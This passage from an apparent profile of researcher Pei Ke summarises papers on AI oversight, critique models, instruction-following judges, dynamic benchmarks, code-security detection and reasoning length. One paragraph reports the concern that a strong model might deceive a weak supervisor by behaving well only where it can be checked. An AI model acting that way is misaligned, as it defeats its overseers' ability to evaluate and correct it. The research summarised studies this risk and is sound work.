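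For oversight, the paper proposes a loop of three models. An attacker writes questions that a learner is likely to answer badly, the learner answers them, and a critic explains the faults so that the learner can improve. People supervise only a small share of cases. Some of the components resemble systems Ke had helped develop. CritiqueLLM is a critic, and AutoDetect (2024), on which Ke is fourth of nine authors, searches for a model's weaknesses as the attacker would. AutoDetect's success rate in finding weaknesses was over 30% on models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

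The loop depends on a reliable critic. Huang and colleagues expect the loop to be feasible for mathematics and programming, but CritiqueLLM's feedback had made ChatGPT's mathematics answers worse. Known answers and program tests can catch some of these errors, but most open-ended questions have neither. Repeated training on model-written text can also make a model's output less varied, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that adding fresh data slows this decline without stopping it. They left open how best to turn critiques into better answers, a question Ke and others took up in a 2025 paper on training critics.

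A further question is whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model at all. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. OpenAI measured the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained model's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scored 60, and the strong model scored 75 when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90 when trained on correct labels, the share would be 0.5. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-4 typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its full ability.

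The main objection is that a strong model might behave well only where its supervisor can check. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) cites a 2024 study of this problem, *Super(ficial)-alignment*, whose subtitle is a warning that strong models may deceive weak ones. A good average score would not rule this out, because the strong model could deceive only in cases the supervisor cannot judge.

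Another approach is to make human supervisors more capable. In a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong, Ke and others, a language model divided complex programs into smaller pieces that people could repair more easily. According to the abstract on *Pei Ke*, this helped non-experts solve 33.3% more competitive programming problems, work 3.3 times as fast and match unassisted experts. The study involved 177 hours of human work. Huang and colleagues list the method as an example of oversight, although it gives people a much larger role than their three-model loop.

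## Research since the move to UESTC, 2025 and 2026

After moving to Chengdu, Ke continued to work with Huang's group, mainly on critique models and on tests of how well language models judge text. Three papers on these topics list Ke at UESTC and Huang at Tsinghua, with Ke in the middle of the author list. The newer work with Ke Qin covers automatically written benchmarks, security flaws in code and the length of models' reasoning. The paper on reasoning length lists only UESTC authors, with Pei Ke as corresponding author.

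### Training critics on the results of their feedback

CritiqueLLM was trained on critiques written by GPT-4, and its advice sometimes made answers worse. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) instead used Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). This method rewards a critique if another model can use it to improve an answer, regardless of how convincing the critique is by itself. Ke is fourth of eleven authors, most of whom work at the China Telecom Research Institute.

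Training starts with an answer from one model, the actor. The critic writes four critiques of this answer, and the actor uses each critique to write five revised answers. A third model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, then compares each revised answer with the original. The revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The average is the critique utility:

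CU = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

Each s is the score of one revised answer. Language models may favour an answer because of its position, so the judge compares every pair in both orders. Each utility value therefore combines ten verdicts.

In an invented example, an answer to a maths problem contains a subtraction error. One critique asks for more detail and leads to five revisions. One is better than the original, two are equally good and two are worse, so the critique's utility is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4. Another critique points out the subtraction error and leads to four better revisions and one tie, so its utility is 0.9. Utility measures how often a revision beats the original but not by how much, so correcting a serious error can earn the same reward as polishing a sentence.

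Training makes useful critiques more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original critic. The ideal result is a critic that writes critique c with probability

p*(c), proportional to p(c) · exp(CU(c) / β)

where p(c) is the probability before training and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β were 0.5, the critique with a utility of 0.9 would become about 2.7 times as probable relative to the one with 0.4.

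Yu and colleagues trained five critics in this way. They also trained each critic on the same critiques by a more direct method, in which the judge model chose the better of two critiques without considering the revisions. The table shows the results for the best critic, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and for a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family without critic training. GPT-4 judged the revisions, and the values are average critique utilities multiplied by 100.

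| Task | Before training | Direct method | RCO | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75.8 | 68.7 | 87.0 | 82.6 |
| Summarisation | 78.4 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 82.4 | 94.2 | 86.3 |
| Mathematics | 69.8 | 63.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Programming | 73.1 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| All tasks | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 82.2 |

When the actors revised their answers without any critique, the overall value was 72.6, so the untrained critic had added little.

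RCO trains critics to increase critique utility, so accuracy on problems with known answers is stronger evidence of its benefit. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the actors' first answers were correct 17.1% of the time. Revision raised this to 25.4% with the untrained critic, 21.9% with the directly trained one and 32.3% with RCO. Some of this improvement may come from the critic solving problems that a weaker actor could not. The gain in programming was smaller, with accuracy on one standard set rising from 35.8% to 39.3% with the untrained critic and 41.1% with RCO.

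Human evaluators also compared RCO with the direct method on 200 answers. They preferred RCO's critique in 38% of cases and the direct method's in 29.5%. They preferred RCO's revised answers by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27%. The direct method's critiques were often more thorough but gave vaguer advice, which suggests that the critique people like best is not always the most useful.

RCO requires many comparisons: 40 for every original answer, with four critiques and five revisions per critique. It still did better than the direct method when it used only two critiques and one revision per critique. The actors were Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, so the results do not show how much such a critic would help a stronger model. Yu and colleagues also did not train the actors, and a model trained to use criticism might benefit more.

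### IF-CRITIC: checking instructions one constraint at a time

In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that checks a reply against each constraint in a request separately. If the request were "Describe the museum in three sentences, give its opening hours and don't mention the café," a single score would not show which constraints the model had ignored. The paper appeared at ACL 2026, with Ke as fourth of nine authors.

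One model first turns the instruction into a checklist of constraints. In a manual check of 1,000 checklists, 97.5% were entirely correct. IF-CRITIC then goes through the list in a single pass, writing a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for each constraint. Earlier systems usually checked each constraint in a separate pass, which takes more computation.

The training data started with 55,000 instructions and two answers to each. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote five critiques of every answer, which the researchers filtered in four steps:

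- Two other language models checked the explanations and whether the verdicts matched them. The researchers discarded the 11.3% that failed.
- For constraints on length, a program counted the words or characters, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critiques accordingly. Language models often count badly.
- The critiques voted on each verdict, and the researchers dropped a constraint if fewer than 75% agreed.
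- From the explanations that supported the winning verdict, the researchers kept the one most similar to the others.

They checked 353 of the resulting verdicts by hand and found 96% correct.

IF-CRITIC, which is based on a model with 14 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce these critiques. A second stage corrected its mistakes on single constraints. For example, if a critique covered five constraints and got only the fourth wrong, the researchers made a copy with the right verdict and a suitable explanation for that constraint, left the other four unchanged, and trained the model to prefer the copy. Because the two versions differ in only one place, the model can learn exactly what was wrong. This stage raised the average score on four test sets from 0.819 to 0.865. Ordinary preference training, which compares critiques that may differ throughout, lowered it to 0.805.

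These are F1 scores, which rise when a judge finds violations and fall when it raises false alarms. The researchers calculated F1 separately for violated and satisfied constraints and averaged the two. The table compares IF-CRITIC with two commercial models, each using the prompt that gave it the better overall average.

| Test set | o4-mini | Gemini-3-Pro | IF-CRITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCritic | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
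| CFBench | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| TRACE | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Multi-IF | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

IF-CRITIC had the highest average, 0.866, compared with 0.857 for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.849 for o4-mini. The lead is narrow and comes from only two of the four sets, one of which, EvalCritic, is the researchers' own. Both commercial models did better on Multi-IF, where a program checks whether an answer follows the instruction. The result is more impressive given IF-CRITIC's size, and it also beat the 0.815 of DeepSeek-R1, whose critiques it was trained on. Filtering those critiques probably accounts for much of this, since a version trained on the unfiltered ones averaged only 0.790.

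A judge that needs little compute is particularly useful for training other models. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using the share of constraints it satisfied as the reward. On a test of following developers' standing instructions, that share rose from 60.3% to 81.2%. When QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, was the judge instead, the share rose to 76.3%, and each training step took about three times as long.

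In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 judge models on ranking several answers to each of 842 instructions, using human-checked labels. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, reached a rank correlation of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for human judges, so training with such models still risks rewarding the wrong answers.

### DyBenchEval: language models as authors of tests

Fixed tests such as AlignBench suffer from data contamination. Developers train language models on internet text that can include published test questions and answers, so a model may score well from memory. According to *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, scores on two common benchmarks also fall sharply after changes that don't affect the meaning, such as rephrasing a question or reordering the answer options.

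*Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys the shift from fixed benchmarks to dynamic ones, which avoid reusing the same questions. Language models can write new questions quickly, but those questions also need checking. Chen and colleagues found that the field had no standard criteria for evaluating dynamic benchmarks.

DyBenchEval (2026), the benchmark Ke wrote with both Huang and Qin, compares how well different language models write such tests. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology page *Pei Ke*, the suite includes a seed dataset covering four domains and seven tasks as the basis for new questions and answers. Some areas have little data, so a method called cross data filling uses similarities between domains and between tasks to add material.

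Automatic metrics then score the new questions, their answers and the relationship between the two for coherence, correctness and diversity. A test needs all three. In arithmetic, for example, a question about train times with an answer in kilograms is incoherent. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses a point. A hundred versions of the same sum with different names test only one skill, even if they are all correct.

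Correctness is the hardest of these to check, because the answer key comes from the same model as the question. *BenchBench* (2026), a similar project by other researchers, describes one solution. A designer model receives a structured description of an existing benchmark and writes a set number of questions with reference answers. A fixed panel of models then answers them. Answers that can be checked objectively are marked right or wrong, and the rest are scored between 0 and 1 under a written rubric. The panel's results help identify faulty questions and show how well the test distinguishes between models.

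With DyBenchEval, Ke and colleagues found deficiencies in how 11 widely used language models, both open and closed, write test questions across different domains and tasks. A model that answers questions well may still write poor ones. Anyone who replaces a contaminated benchmark with automatically written questions therefore has to check them, or mistakes in the questions will distort the scores of the models being tested.

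### Code security and shorter reasoning

RIRE (2026), with Xianda Du as first author, Ke second and Qin last, is a method for training language models to find security flaws in program code. Models that learn only to label code as safe or vulnerable often fail on code unlike their training examples. RIRE also uses the repaired version of the code. Comparing the two versions shows what the flaw was, which helps a language model write a sound explanation for the label. The repair also helps decide which of two labels with explanations is better, and the detector learns from that preference. According to the abstract on *Pei Ke*, RIRE outperformed strong competing methods on five datasets, especially on data from sources it had not trained on. RCO and RIRE both use a corrected version to judge a criticism of the original, but RIRE starts from an existing repair.

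The other 2026 paper deals with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, even for easy questions. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, trained such models to reason briefly when they are confident and at greater length when they are not. CAT measures confidence by self-certainty:

SC = the average over all positions of KL(U ‖ P)

P contains the model's probabilities for the next word, and U gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. KL measures how much they differ, so it is high when the model gives most of the probability to a few words.

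For each of 2,000 maths questions, a model writes 20 answers, which the researchers form into pairs. The model learns to prefer the shorter answer if both are correct, and the longer one if both are wrong, since more thought might have helped. Self-certainty determines which pairs to keep and how much each one counts. Training strongly favours short, confident correct answers over long, hesitant ones, and penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

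With Qwen3-8B, an open model, CAT shortened the answers and slightly raised accuracy on three tests:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy with CAT | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 96.6% | 36.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 76.7% | 18.4% |
| GPQA | 59.9% | 60.9% | 33.4% |

ConCISE, a competing method, reduced the length by 48.1% on MATH-500, but accuracy fell to 94.1%. CAT's accuracy gains are less certain than its reductions in length. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gain there is less than one question per run. Qwen3-8B also had few examples from which to learn when to reason for longer, because only 40 of its 1,557 training pairs consisted of two wrong answers. CAT needs known answers to build the pairs, and Jiang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and science.

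### Students, funding and other topics

*CAT* is also the best evidence of Ke's working environment in Chengdu. It lists Ke and Qin at UESTC's Laboratory of Intelligent Collaborative Computing and at a Sichuan provincial key laboratory for "ubiquitous intelligence and trusted services". The other three authors, Qizhi Jiang, Shuo Wang and Yuhang Song, have UESTC student email addresses. As corresponding author, Ke probably guided their project, but this does not establish who formally supervises them. Qin's UESTC staff page lists Qin as a doctoral supervisor.

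The acknowledgements list four funding sources: a Sichuan science and technology programme, a national project on chronic diseases, the central government's research funds for universities, and a fund for large language models that carries Zhipu's name. They do not show which researcher holds each grant.

HPSS (2025), whose first two authors are Bosi Wen and Ke, searches for better prompts for language models that grade text. MACBench (2026), which Ke wrote with Wen, Huang, Tang and others, tests whether coding agents can keep a web application working as the user's requirements change. The best of four models satisfied 70.6% of the checklist items but fully completed only 10.7% of the projects. Wen, Huang and Tang are long-standing collaborators of Ke's, so the Ke listed on MACBench is clearly the same person.

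Ke's authorship of the 2026 papers on conversational retrieval and web agents is less certain. The Anthology attributes both to Ke, but none of their co-authors appear on Ke's papers with Huang or Qin.
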